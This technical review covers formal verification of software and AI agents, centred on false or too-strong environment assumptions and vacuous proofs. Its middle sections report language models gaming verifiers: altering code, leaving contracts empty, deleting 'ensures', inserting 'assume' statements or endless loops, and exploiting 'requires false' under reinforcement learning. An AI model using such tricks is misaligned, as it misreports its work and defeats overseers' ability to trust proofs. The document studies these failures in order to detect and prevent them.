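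IronSpec, a tool by Goldweber and colleagues, changes the specification and leaves the code alone. It strengthens a guarantee and checks whether the existing proof still holds. If it does, the code does more than the specification requires, and a developer has to decide whether the difference matters. The tool also looks for weaker preconditions that still verify, which show that the original excluded inputs unnecessarily. Specifications are shorter than programs, so there are fewer changes to try. A tool can also compare the logical strength of two specifications and skip changes that can't reveal anything.

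IronSpec found ten faults in the specifications of six real verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Besides mutation testing, it uses an automatic search for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained and small proofs that developers write about particular inputs. Amaral and colleagues credit mutation testing with only two faults, so the results support testing specifications in general more than they support mutation testing alone.

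Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that mutation may find nothing if the specification and the code are both faulty and the code is at least as weak as the specification. They call this case rare, but it could be more common when one author writes both and adjusts the specification until the code passes.

### A false assumption that fits the code

The table compares the careless agent with the careful agent, each paired with the assumption "every request succeeds", to show how much these tests can detect.

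| Test | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can the assumption hold? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agent delete a file? | Yes | Yes |
| Replace "copied" with false | Proof fails, so not vacuous | Proof fails, so not vacuous |
| Delete the assumption | Proof fails: one "failed" answer loses a file | Proof fails: endless failures leave a move unfinished |
| Weaken the assumption to GF done | Proof fails | Proof survives |
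| Delete the agent's code for retrying | No such code | Proof survives |

The first three tests find nothing wrong with either agent. Deleting the assumption shows that both proofs need it, though the counterexamples differ in a way an overseer would notice. The last two tests produce warnings only for the careful agent, because its assumption is stronger than necessary and its retry code has no purpose in a model where requests never fail.

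The careless agent gets no such warning because "every request succeeds" is its weakest assumption, so mutation finds no slack. An author who tailors an assumption to a specific fault will therefore do better on these two tests than one who carelessly assumes too much about a good system.

Another test is to check whether the server in the model can ever answer "failed". It can't, which would raise a question about both agents, because an overseer who sees "failed" in the interface might ask why. The verifier can't determine whether the real server ever fails, but the counterexample from deleting the assumption shows the overseer what to look for in that server's logs. A single "failed" answer there would prove the assumption false.

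## Experiments with language models that write contracts or are trained on a verifier's verdict

A precondition is a small environment model because it describes the inputs that code may receive from callers, users or other machines it doesn't control. The most detailed measurements of the assumptions that language models write cover preconditions of single methods, which researchers can test by running the code.

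### Scoring the two halves of a contract

Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness to measure how much of a Java method's behaviour a verified contract describes. The tool scores the precondition and the postcondition separately because they often need opposite fixes. In the case-swapping contract that excluded "+" and "~", the precondition was too strong and the postcondition too weak.

The scores depend on examples of what the method does. An automatic procedure runs a known-correct version of the method on many inputs. An input counts as valid if the method returns normally and invalid if it crashes or times out. For each valid input, the procedure records the correct output and generates up to five wrong ones, for instance by adding 1 or 2 to a number.

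| Score | What it measures | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| PreCorr | Share of valid inputs that the precondition admits | Precondition too strong |
| PreComp | Share of invalid inputs that the precondition excludes | Precondition too weak |
| PostCorr | Share of real outputs that the contract accepts | Postcondition wrong |
| PostComp | Share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects | Postcondition too weak, or precondition too strong |

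For each check, Spec-Harness replaces the method's code with fixed values, then has the verifier try to prove that the contract accepts those values and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, Spec-Harness drops the check and computes the score from the rest.

PreCorr is the score that detects a too-strong precondition. If ψ is the precondition and T⁺ is the set of valid inputs with a decided check, then

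PreCorr = (number of inputs i in T⁺ for which the verifier proves ψ(i)) / (number of inputs in T⁺).

If we treat the server's answer as the input to the careless file agent, then "done", "failed" and "timed out" are all valid inputs, because the agent returns normally after each. The precondition "the answer is 'done'" admits only one of the three, so its PreCorr is 1/3. The score is low even though the agent behaves wrongly after "failed", because PreCorr depends only on whether the code returns. But if the agent crashed on "failed", that answer would count as invalid, and excluding it would raise the contract's PreComp. Misu and colleagues avoid this problem by using code they know to be correct.

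A precondition that is too strong also lowers PostComp. A contract with precondition ψ and postcondition φ means ψ(x) ⇒ φ(x, y). If ψ excludes the input x, this is true for every output y, so the contract can't reject a wrong output for that input. For the same reason, the exclusion can raise PostCorr but not lower it.

PreCorr tests each contract on only five valid inputs, so a precondition that excludes one rare case can still get a perfect score. The procedure chooses inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible, and the five reach about 98% of the methods' branches. Two doctoral students rated 100 verified contracts without seeing the scores, and their ratings matched PreCorr fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

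### What 14,936 verified contracts contained

Misu and colleagues compared six language models with two older tools on 120 methods from the SpecGenBench benchmark and 662 from FormalBench. The models included CodeLlama, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each model with 11 prompt configurations on both benchmarks, for a total of 132 runs, and the older tools added four. The 136 runs produced 14,936 contracts that the verifier accepted.

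Of the 22.7% of accepted outputs without a postcondition, more than half (1,888) contained only the original method, with no contract. With one combination of model and prompt, the verifier accepted 255 FormalBench methods that the model had not annotated. In another 5.6% of the accepted outputs, the model had changed the program, usually the body of the method, so the verifier had checked different code. Comparing the submitted code with the original reveals these changes immediately.

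Spec-Harness counts a postcondition as adequate if PostCorr and PostComp both reach 0.75. Only 35.6% of the verified contracts met this standard. Most failures were on PostComp, which 40.1% passed, compared with 65.2% for PostCorr. The combined standard matched the two raters' overall judgement for only 67 of 100 contracts, and most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs. The 35.6% figure is therefore better evidence about weak postconditions than about strong preconditions.

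### Houdini and the precondition nobody refutes

Houdini, a tool that uses no AI, had the highest verification rates. The verifier accepted Houdini's contracts for 94.2% of the SpecGenBench methods and 66.9% of the FormalBench methods. The best language model configurations reached 68.3% and 37.6%.

Houdini generates a large set of candidate conditions by filling templates with the method's variables. It runs the verifier on them, deletes every candidate that the verifier refutes, and repeats this until the rest verify. This works for postconditions, because the verifier can refute a false one by finding an input on which the code violates it. But the verifier can't refute a precondition, because adding one only reduces the number of cases to check, as Hoare's rule of consequence implies.

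Suppose the templates for a number x include x > 0, x = 0 and x < 0. All three survive as preconditions, but no number satisfies them all. The verifier then has no cases to check, so false postconditions survive too.

Houdini produced 463 verified contracts with a postcondition, and in 90.7% of them (about 420), the precondition rejected every valid input that Spec-Harness tried. Its postconditions were adequate for only 2% of SpecGenBench methods and 0% of FormalBench methods. Yet its PreComp score was at least 0.75 for more than 40% of the methods that have invalid inputs, because a precondition that rejects every input also rejects the invalid ones.

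Houdini's vacuous passes follow from its search rule, which keeps whatever the verifier does not refute. The tool has no goals and no information about faults in the code. An AI author that edits a contract until the verifier accepts it could follow the same rule, although a language model is less likely to propose three contradictory conditions.

In a larger program, a verifier requires each caller to prove that its inputs satisfy the precondition of the method it calls. If a method requires x > 0 and a caller passes x = 0, the verifier rejects the call. The benchmark methods have no callers, and neither does the outermost layer of a real system, where inputs come from people and servers. An overseer can fill this gap by writing callers that pass the inputs that matter, including "failed" and "timed out".

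### Agents that can see their scores

Misu and colleagues then gave the four scores to three coding agents. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent the researchers built for the purpose, ran on gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent worked on 120 methods from each benchmark, with at most ten tool calls per method. In one condition the agent could run only the verifier, while in the other it could also run Spec-Harness and was told to submit once both postcondition scores reached 0.75. The final scores came from tests the agents had never used.

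The last column of the table is the published fraction of methods with a PreCorr of at least 0.75 divided by the fraction that verified, so it is approximate.

| Agent and benchmark | Verified | Adequate postcondition | Verified contracts with PreCorr ≥ 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% | 79% → 92% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% | 72% → 84% |
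| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% | 82% → 95% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% | 68% → 87% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% | 80% → 93% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% | 60% → 84% |

Feedback increased the share of adequate postconditions in all six comparisons. The increase was statistically significant in three of them, for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. But stronger postconditions are harder to prove. With feedback, Claude Code submitted 37 contracts that met the target scores but didn't verify, and tasks took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long.

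The first figures in the last column are the closest estimate here of how often preconditions are too strong. With only the verifier to guide them, the agents missed the PreCorr target in 18% to 40% of their verified contracts. Some of these misses may have other causes. A contract misses the target if the prover can't decide any of its checks. The verifier was also set to assume that objects are never null, which can count against a method that handles null correctly. Even so, too-strong preconditions look fairly common in contracts written by recent agents.

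Part of the improvement after feedback comes from contracts that no longer verified. Claude Code still wrote good preconditions for 68% of all SpecGenBench methods, but fewer of its contracts verified. Codex wrote good preconditions for 84% of SpecGenBench methods, up from 72%, although its instructions mentioned only the postcondition scores. This makes sense because excluding valid inputs lowers PostComp. Testing postconditions on a wide range of inputs therefore also gives the author some incentive to keep the precondition weak.

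### Acceptance without a link to the specification

A verified program can also prove little because its proof has no connection with the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this for programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny and a compiler translated into Python. They reproduced a method by Li and others and drew ten samples for each problem.

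A generated program passes their check if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function from the specification, such as one that defines when a number is the maximum of a list. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

| Benchmark | Verifier accepted | Had any postcondition | Mentioned the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
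| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The roughly fortyfold gap is weak evidence of whether Claude tried to avoid hard proofs, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. It contained a method to fill in and a series of test cases written as "expect" statements. Dafny assumes that an "expect" statement is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs, so the verifier assumed that the tests would pass. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the mismatch to using acceptance as a measure of quality, not to a defect in the method they reproduced.

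The check is also purely syntactic. It rejects a meaningful postcondition written directly into the code, such as "the result is twice x", and accepts an always-true predicate from the specification. It doesn't examine preconditions, so a method with "requires false" would pass if its postcondition mentioned the right predicate.

Vempaty and colleagues built their own system so that every program it produces passes verification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the researchers note that a failed test alone does not show that the specification is at fault.

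### Training on tasks with weak contracts

A model that is repeatedly rewarded for passing a verifier may learn to pass in ways its trainers didn't want. Misu and colleagues applied mild pressure of this kind by having an optimizer rewrite prompts for GPT-4o to increase the verification rate. The optimizer raised the weakest prompt's rate on SpecGenBench from 39.8% to 46.6% but never beat the best handwritten prompt. They did not run Spec-Harness on the resulting contracts, so the experiment can't show whether the preconditions became stronger.

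Reinforcement learning selects more strongly for rewarded outputs, because it changes the model itself to make them more likely. For his master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for contracts supplied with each task. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Code that compiled but failed verification earned part of the reward, so these figures are not pass rates.

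Tan found the constant answers and leaked helper functions mentioned earlier by examining the outputs for five held-out tasks. For a packing problem, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned zero. For a problem about the remaining area of a farm, the model called a supplied function that computed the answer, a·b − a − b + 1. Its outputs also became shorter and more alike during training. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts.

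To remove tasks like these, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one for difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem and how much of the solution it gave away. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a larger collection. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first run remained.

Training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The average held-out reward started at 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. This suggests that weak contracts had inflated the first result. But the second run also used tasks from more sources and a different output format, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

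In a third run, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. It solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% after it. The thesis's headline gain, from 9.7% to 31.1%, is measured against the smaller model from the second run, so it combines the effects of model size, repeated attempts and training.

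The contracts came from the dataset, so the model could not strengthen a precondition. Under the same reward, a model that could write its own preconditions would have earned the maximum score on every task by writing "requires false".

### Training a model to write the contract

In *SpecRL*, the model receives finished Dafny code and writes the precondition, the postcondition and the hints that the verifier needs. The reward has four parts:

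r = 0.05 (readable output) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected).

Each part is awarded only if the output has received all the earlier parts. The wrong outputs come from running the code and altering its results, much as in Spec-Harness. A contract receives none of the parts if it is trivial, if it adds an unproved assumption or if the model has changed the code.

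Without the rule against trivial contracts, "requires false" would earn 0.50, while a serious contract that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20.

The last term also discourages less extreme preconditions. Suppose a method returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A contract that excludes empty arrays can't reject the wrong output 99 for an empty array, so it gets no credit for that test and scores lower than a complete contract. But the reward is still higher for a too-strong precondition than for a failed proof. If a contract fails verification and its author excludes half of the test inputs to make the proof succeed, the reward rises from 0.20 to as much as 0.75. A contract whose preconditions contradict each other less obviously than "requires false" could still earn 0.50 if the rule against trivial contracts missed it.

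The researchers retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice, once without the reward's verification term and once without its wrong-output term, to see what each term contributed. The table shows results for single attempts on 232 programs that were not in the training data.

| Training reward | Contracts that verify | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 17.8% |
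| Without the wrong-output term | Below 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Without the verification term | Below 1.7% | 29.4% |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |

The model trained without the wrong-output term wrote less informative contracts. The one trained without the verification term learned to reject many wrong outputs, but its contracts verified less often than before training. The full reward improved both measures. The absolute figures are low, though. Only 4.4% of the contracts verified, so most of the rejected outputs in the last column must come from contracts that had no proof.

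With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, the full reward almost doubled the share of contracts that verified, to 10.4%, and increased the share of wrong outputs rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%. A different reward, based only on whether the contract implied an existing reference contract, slightly lowered the share of wrong outputs rejected, to 17.6%. That reward gives the same score to all contracts at least as strong as the reference, and some references were weak. In one example, the reference rejected two of eight wrong outputs. Training on the reference produced a contract that rejected five, and the full SpecRL reward produced one that rejected all eight.

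Both measures give the same score whether a contract fails to reject a wrong output because its postcondition is weak or because its precondition excludes the input, so neither isolates the effect of preconditions. SpecRL also scores a contract against the code's actual behavior, so a perfect contract for a faulty program describes the fault. The method can discourage an author from excluding inputs, but it can't establish whether the code handles those inputs correctly.

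### Assumptions inserted into a proof

A model can also leave the contract alone and add an assumption inside the proof. Most verifiers have a statement such as assume(P), which makes them accept P without proof. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) explain in *TLA-Verus* that such statements exist so that people can record trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. If the model assumes the postcondition itself, or "false", the proof succeeds whatever the code does.

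In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe generating training data for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Their models, especially the smaller ones, often made the verifier report success without a real proof, most often by altering the specification. In one example, a model had to prove that a set was finite and had a certain size. It deleted the keyword "ensures", which turned both statements into preconditions, so the model was assuming what it was supposed to prove.

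Other models used "assume" to take the postcondition as given, or added an endless loop before the end of the program. The verifier then accepted any claim about the code after the loop, since that code would never run. Verus has since changed to require evidence that loops end. Di and colleagues reject altered specifications by comparing a fingerprint of each function's contract before and after the model's changes, and they also compare the two versions for added assumptions. They report that without such filters, models cheat increasingly as training continues, but they give no figures for the increase. This would be expected when a model trains on its own accepted proofs, because each accepted trick becomes an example to imitate.

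Benchmarks now have rules against these tricks. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications for which a model must write code and a proof. Their system prevents the model from editing the specification and searches its output for statements that bypass the verifier. They also inspected five successful answers for each language and data source. They found no cheating that the automatic checks had missed, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The models being tested had not written these specifications, so the percentages don't measure how often models tried to insert an assumption.

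Strelbytska and colleagues go further and give separate user accounts to the model that writes the proof, a second model that reviews it and the program that accepts it, so the first model can't approve its own work. The program rejects any statement of trust that wasn't in the task, including one imported under a different name.

Some inserted assumptions are legitimate steps in unfinished work. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude write a specification and proof for a linked list, a chain of records in which each points to its neighbours. Over four phases, with a person pointing out omissions, the number of "assume" statements fell from 75 to 11. The verifier then reported 45 verified items and no errors, although 11 facts still had no proof. All 11 concerned the relation between the chain of pointers and the sequence it represents. A reader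 could find these assumptions by searching for "assume", but a precondition that is too strong is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary part of the contract. The figures come from one project and can't be used to estimate how often models leave such gaps elsewhere.

### Assumptions about behaviour over time

Preconditions describe the environment at a single moment, but an agent's environment model has to cover a sequence of events. Strelbytska and colleagues studied language models that translate specifications covering such sequences from TLA+, a language engineers use to describe databases and other distributed systems, into Verus.

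A TLA+ specification has the form Init ∧ G(Next) ∧ F, ignoring steps that change nothing. Init describes the starting state, Next lists the permitted steps, and F contains fairness assumptions. A typical one is that if an action remains possible, it eventually happens. For the file server, F might include the assumption that the server eventually answers "done" if the agent keeps asking.

The researchers started with 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property to prove. Some properties were false as written, or true only under conditions that the engineers had left out of the specification. A fixed translation program can't correct these problems, so the researchers also used language model agents that were allowed to, and a second model checked that the translation was faithful.

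The agents judged 13,608 of the pairs provable. In 1,235 of these (9%), the translated property was trivial or vacuous, and the verifier accepted it with an empty proof. The fixed program translated only 6,070 pairs, and 145 of its translations (2%) were trivial or vacuous. The two percentages cover different sets of problems, so they don't show that the agents caused the difference. A translated property can also be trivial because the original property was obvious.

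Strelbytska and colleagues write that deciding when an added assumption is "fair" remains a challenge. Their counts of trivial translations don't measure too-strong assumptions. If an agent added "every request succeeds" to make a property provable, the proof would still take work, so the translation would count as well-formed. The rates of too-strong assumptions above all come from preconditions of short Java methods. They show that models make this kind of error, but an overseer can't use them to estimate how often a model's description of a server or another agent would contain it.

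### Error, optimization pressure and intent

A precondition that is too strong can be a mistake, the result of a search for something that passes verification, or a deliberate attempt to hide a fault. The contract often looks the same in all three cases, but each experiment's design narrows down the explanation.

In the Spec-Harness experiments, the code was correct and the models couldn't usefully change it, so there was no fault to hide. A precondition that excluded valid inputs was either a mistake or a way to make a difficult proof easier. Deleting the precondition and rerunning the verifier would help distinguish these explanations. If the proof still succeeds, as it does for the case-swapping method, the proof didn't need the exclusion.

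Houdini shows that a search can produce vacuous contracts without intent. Tan's first run shows a similar effect in a language model, except that training made the behaviour a lasting habit. The deletion of the "ensures" keyword is harder to classify. It could have begun as a mistake that happened to pass verification, and training on accepted proofs could then have taught the model to repeat it. For an overseer, a learned habit can be as dangerous as a plan, because both will recur whenever they lead to a pass.

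Researchers would need a different experiment to look for the sign of intent described earlier, which is assumptions that exclude only the inputs on which the model's own code fails. The model would write both the code and the precondition, for tasks hard enough that its code sometimes failed on inputs the researchers knew about. In some runs, they could tell the model that these inputs occur in real use. If it still excluded them only when its code failed on them, a mistake would be an unlikely explanation. Training might still have produced the pattern without any plan to deceive, so researchers would also want to see whether the model disclosed the exclusion when asked which inputs its code could handle.

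## Verified systems that failed because an assumption was false

People who want their systems to work also write false assumptions into environment models. Their mistakes are a useful baseline, because an AI could make the same ones without intending to game the verifier.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes that had machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one, even if some of them crash. Chapar stores values under names and guarantees causal consistency, which roughly means that nobody can see an effect without also being able to see its cause.

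The researchers read the source code and specifications, noted what each system assumed, and guessed which of these assumptions might be false. They tested their guesses with a program that disturbed the network and the file system in ways a real operating system permits, such as duplicating packets or cutting off a disk write halfway. They also checked whether bugs in one system, or in similar unverified systems, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

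| Location | Bugs | Example of a false assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | One read from the network returns a whole request | Server crashes |
| Disk operations | 3 | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | Server keeps crashing when it tries to recover |
| Resource limits | 3 | Packets can be any size | Server stops answering clients |
| Specification | 2 | The specification forbids executing a request twice | A server that does so passes verification |
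| Verification tools | 3 | The tools report an error if the prover crashes | Incorrect programs pass verification |

The first three rows concern the shim layer, the mostly unproved code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The shim layer, specification and auxiliary tools typically total only a few hundred lines. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves.

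The two specification bugs are the kind of weak guarantee that mutation testing looks for. IronFleet's server ignores duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The researchers switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a sample client program tested a condition at a point where it was always true.

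### A packet that arrives twice

One of Chapar's communication bugs shows how a false assumption led to a failure:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers A's first update to client C's server a second time.
4. Client C reads "Reply", then looks up "key" and finds "NA".

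Before a Chapar server applies an update, it checks that it already has every update on which the new one depends. This check is sufficient if the network delivers each message exactly once, as the underlying algorithm assumes. But the servers communicated over UDP, which can lose, duplicate or reorder packets. An old update that arrived again passed the check and overwrote newer data. A client could then see a reply but not the request that caused it, which violates causal consistency. When a packet was lost, the receiving server never got the missing update, so it never applied later updates that depended on it.

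Chapar's proof contained no error. Its developers replied that causal consistency holds if the communication properties stated in their model hold. They had proved the system premise of the rule for discharging assumptions, but the environment premise was false. They suggested replacing UDP or adding acknowledgements to bring the network closer to the model. They also suggested modelling reordered packets, which would make the model more accurate but require a new proof.

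Other false assumptions were never listed. A Verdi server crashed when another server rejoined the group more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that collected the missing requests came from verified code, but it called itself for each one until it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover stack memory use, so an overseer who read only the stated assumptions would have had no reason to object.

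### Why the protocols held up

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the code contains one error and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it, whereas a single error is enough in the shim layer. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, and 12 of them were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the bug totals of the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users.

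This redundancy works best when the two errors are independent. An author who changes the environment model until faulty code passes creates an error in the model that matches the one in the code. Verification would then offer much less protection than it did for these three prototypes, even if the author did not intend to deceive.

The study can't provide a failure rate for verified software because nobody counted the true assumptions, and a search for bugs rarely turns up false ones that do no harm. For example, the careful file agent would lose no files even if its proof wrongly assumed that every request succeeds, so nobody would report a bug. The researchers also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere.

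They turned their methods into testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tools around these bugs, so the figure doesn't show how many new ones the tools would find. It does suggest that many false assumptions are easy to expose once somebody tests the real environment.

### A Wi-Fi proof that stopped too early

WPA2 is a Wi-Fi security standard. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the right credentials and to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for this handshake. Such proofs established that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner.

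*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) described a flaw that let an attacker within radio range make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset counters that must never repeat under the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some traffic. The proved properties were still true, because the attacker never learned the key and could not impersonate either side in the handshake. But the proofs did not model key installation, so they could not rule out a device installing the same key twice. The omission resembles leaving "failed" off the file agent's list of possible answers.

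Other researchers had separately proved that the encryption method was secure. But the encryption is secure only if its environment, which includes the handshake, never causes a counter value to repeat under the same key. Neither proof established that this condition held, and the gap remained for more than a decade in a standard that many experts had studied.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. It includes the handshake, the encryption and their interactions, and it lets an attacker exploit repeated counter values. Earlier models usually made the stronger assumption that encryption was perfect. The new model reproduces the attacks when the countermeasures are left out, and the paper uses it to prove that the patched protocol meets its security guarantees.

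### Publishing the assumptions in advance

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. Its developers have proved that its C code, about 10,000 lines in one version, matches its specification. They also publish a plain-language list of what this proof relies on. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

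- The kernel's assembly code is correct. The ARM version has about 340 lines of it.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the machine in the right starting state.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.

The prover helps keep the list of assumptions complete. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every C function the kernel can call must have either a proof or an explicit assumption, or the whole proof fails. This check doesn't cover how virtual memory affects the kernel's own memory accesses. The developers had to work out the necessary conditions themselves, and they acknowledge that the prover can't detect a missing one.

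Some assumptions have become unnecessary. On some processors, for example, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

Hardware research has made other assumptions look less safe. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel. The developers write that they know this is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing channels. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, extract secrets by measuring how long memory accesses take. They don't refute the proof, since it excludes such channels, but they show how much that exclusion can matter in practice.

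Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is a more direct problem. Rapid, repeated access to some memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells, so memory on an affected machine doesn't behave as the model predicts. The other seL4 proofs also depend on memory behaving as modelled.

seL4's developers argue that checking hardware and a short list of assumptions is much easier than checking a large software system as well. The list does give an overseer specific questions to ask, such as whether any device writes directly to memory. But "the hardware behaves as the model predicts" takes only one line to write, and nobody can check it completely.

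### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in part of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

One of those four was a false environment model. The library speeds up digital signatures with processor instructions that work on several numbers at once. Its proofs rely on axioms that describe these instructions, and the description of multiplication was wrong. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, reported the error. A proof that relies on a false axiom gives no assurance, although the code may still be correct.

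A few days earlier, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, had written on Cryspen's behalf that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi disagrees, but part of the dispute is about whether a wrong specification counts as such a bug. A wrong specification matters to someone who relies on the proof, whether or not it counts as a bug.

Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree that many bugs are outside what the proofs cover. Bhargavan describes nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library he helped develop. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and added 1,800 lines of unverified C to connect it to different platforms. They twice had to correct a high-level specification, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C, typically on platforms the developers had not tested. Bhargavan himself introduced one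 of the recent bugs in Cryspen's newer library, in code his test machines never ran.

### Software that AI agents wrote and proved

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files, in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but users also open archives from strangers.

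*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere, both of which occurred when an archive's header gave an enormous size. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which had no proofs. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

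These faults were in the same kinds of places as the faults in human-verified systems. The case doesn't show that AI authors are as reliable as human experts, because it is a single project and the search was mainly for crashes and memory errors. It also isn't evidence about deliberate gaming, because we can't tell from the bug why the agents left the archive reader unproved.

An overseer also has to trust the proof checker. A bug fixed in July 2026 could make Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accept any statement as a theorem (Lean, 2026). Openwall (2026) reports that the kernel and an independent checker had both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. The second checker did not have the same bug, but one proof could exploit separate bugs in both. Using two checkers therefore makes it less likely that a false proof is accepted, but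 doesn't rule it out.

Newer projects on AI-written proofs state their assumptions more clearly. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that proves that a program finishes without crashing or misusing memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proof covers every operating system response included in the environment model. Such a proof would expose Verdi's mistake about network reads only if the model allowed a read to return part of a request. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs of software fixes depend on the executed code matching the verified version. They test this by running the code and having auditors look for a mismatch.

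Some agents decide whether to take an action by using a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the action's results. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model can wrongly predict that a harmful action is safe.

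## Who should write and check an agent's environment model

Some researchers want verifiers to oversee AI agents whose surroundings include people, ecosystems or the whole economy, which would take a far larger environment model than a file server does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue for such verification because testing can miss serious failures and because an AI system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

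A "guaranteed safe" AI system, as they define it, comes with three components:

- a world model, their term for an environment model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't

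Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it can check that the file agent deletes a file only after the server answers "done". Checking that no file is ever lost requires a world model, because that outcome depends on what the server has actually done when it answers "done".

The definition requires the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate the real environment, which means it should allow at least everything the environment can do and err towards assumptions that are too weak. This makes even human behaviour easier to model, because nobody has to predict what a person will choose to do. The model can include a range of possible actions, and the proof has to cover all of them.

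However, a more permissive model makes guarantees harder to prove. A real server might report "done" and lose the copy a week later. If the model allows this, no agent can safely delete an original, so the verifier rejects the careful file agent as well as the careless one. Somebody then has to decide whether to exclude lost copies from the model, forbid deletion or accept a small risk.

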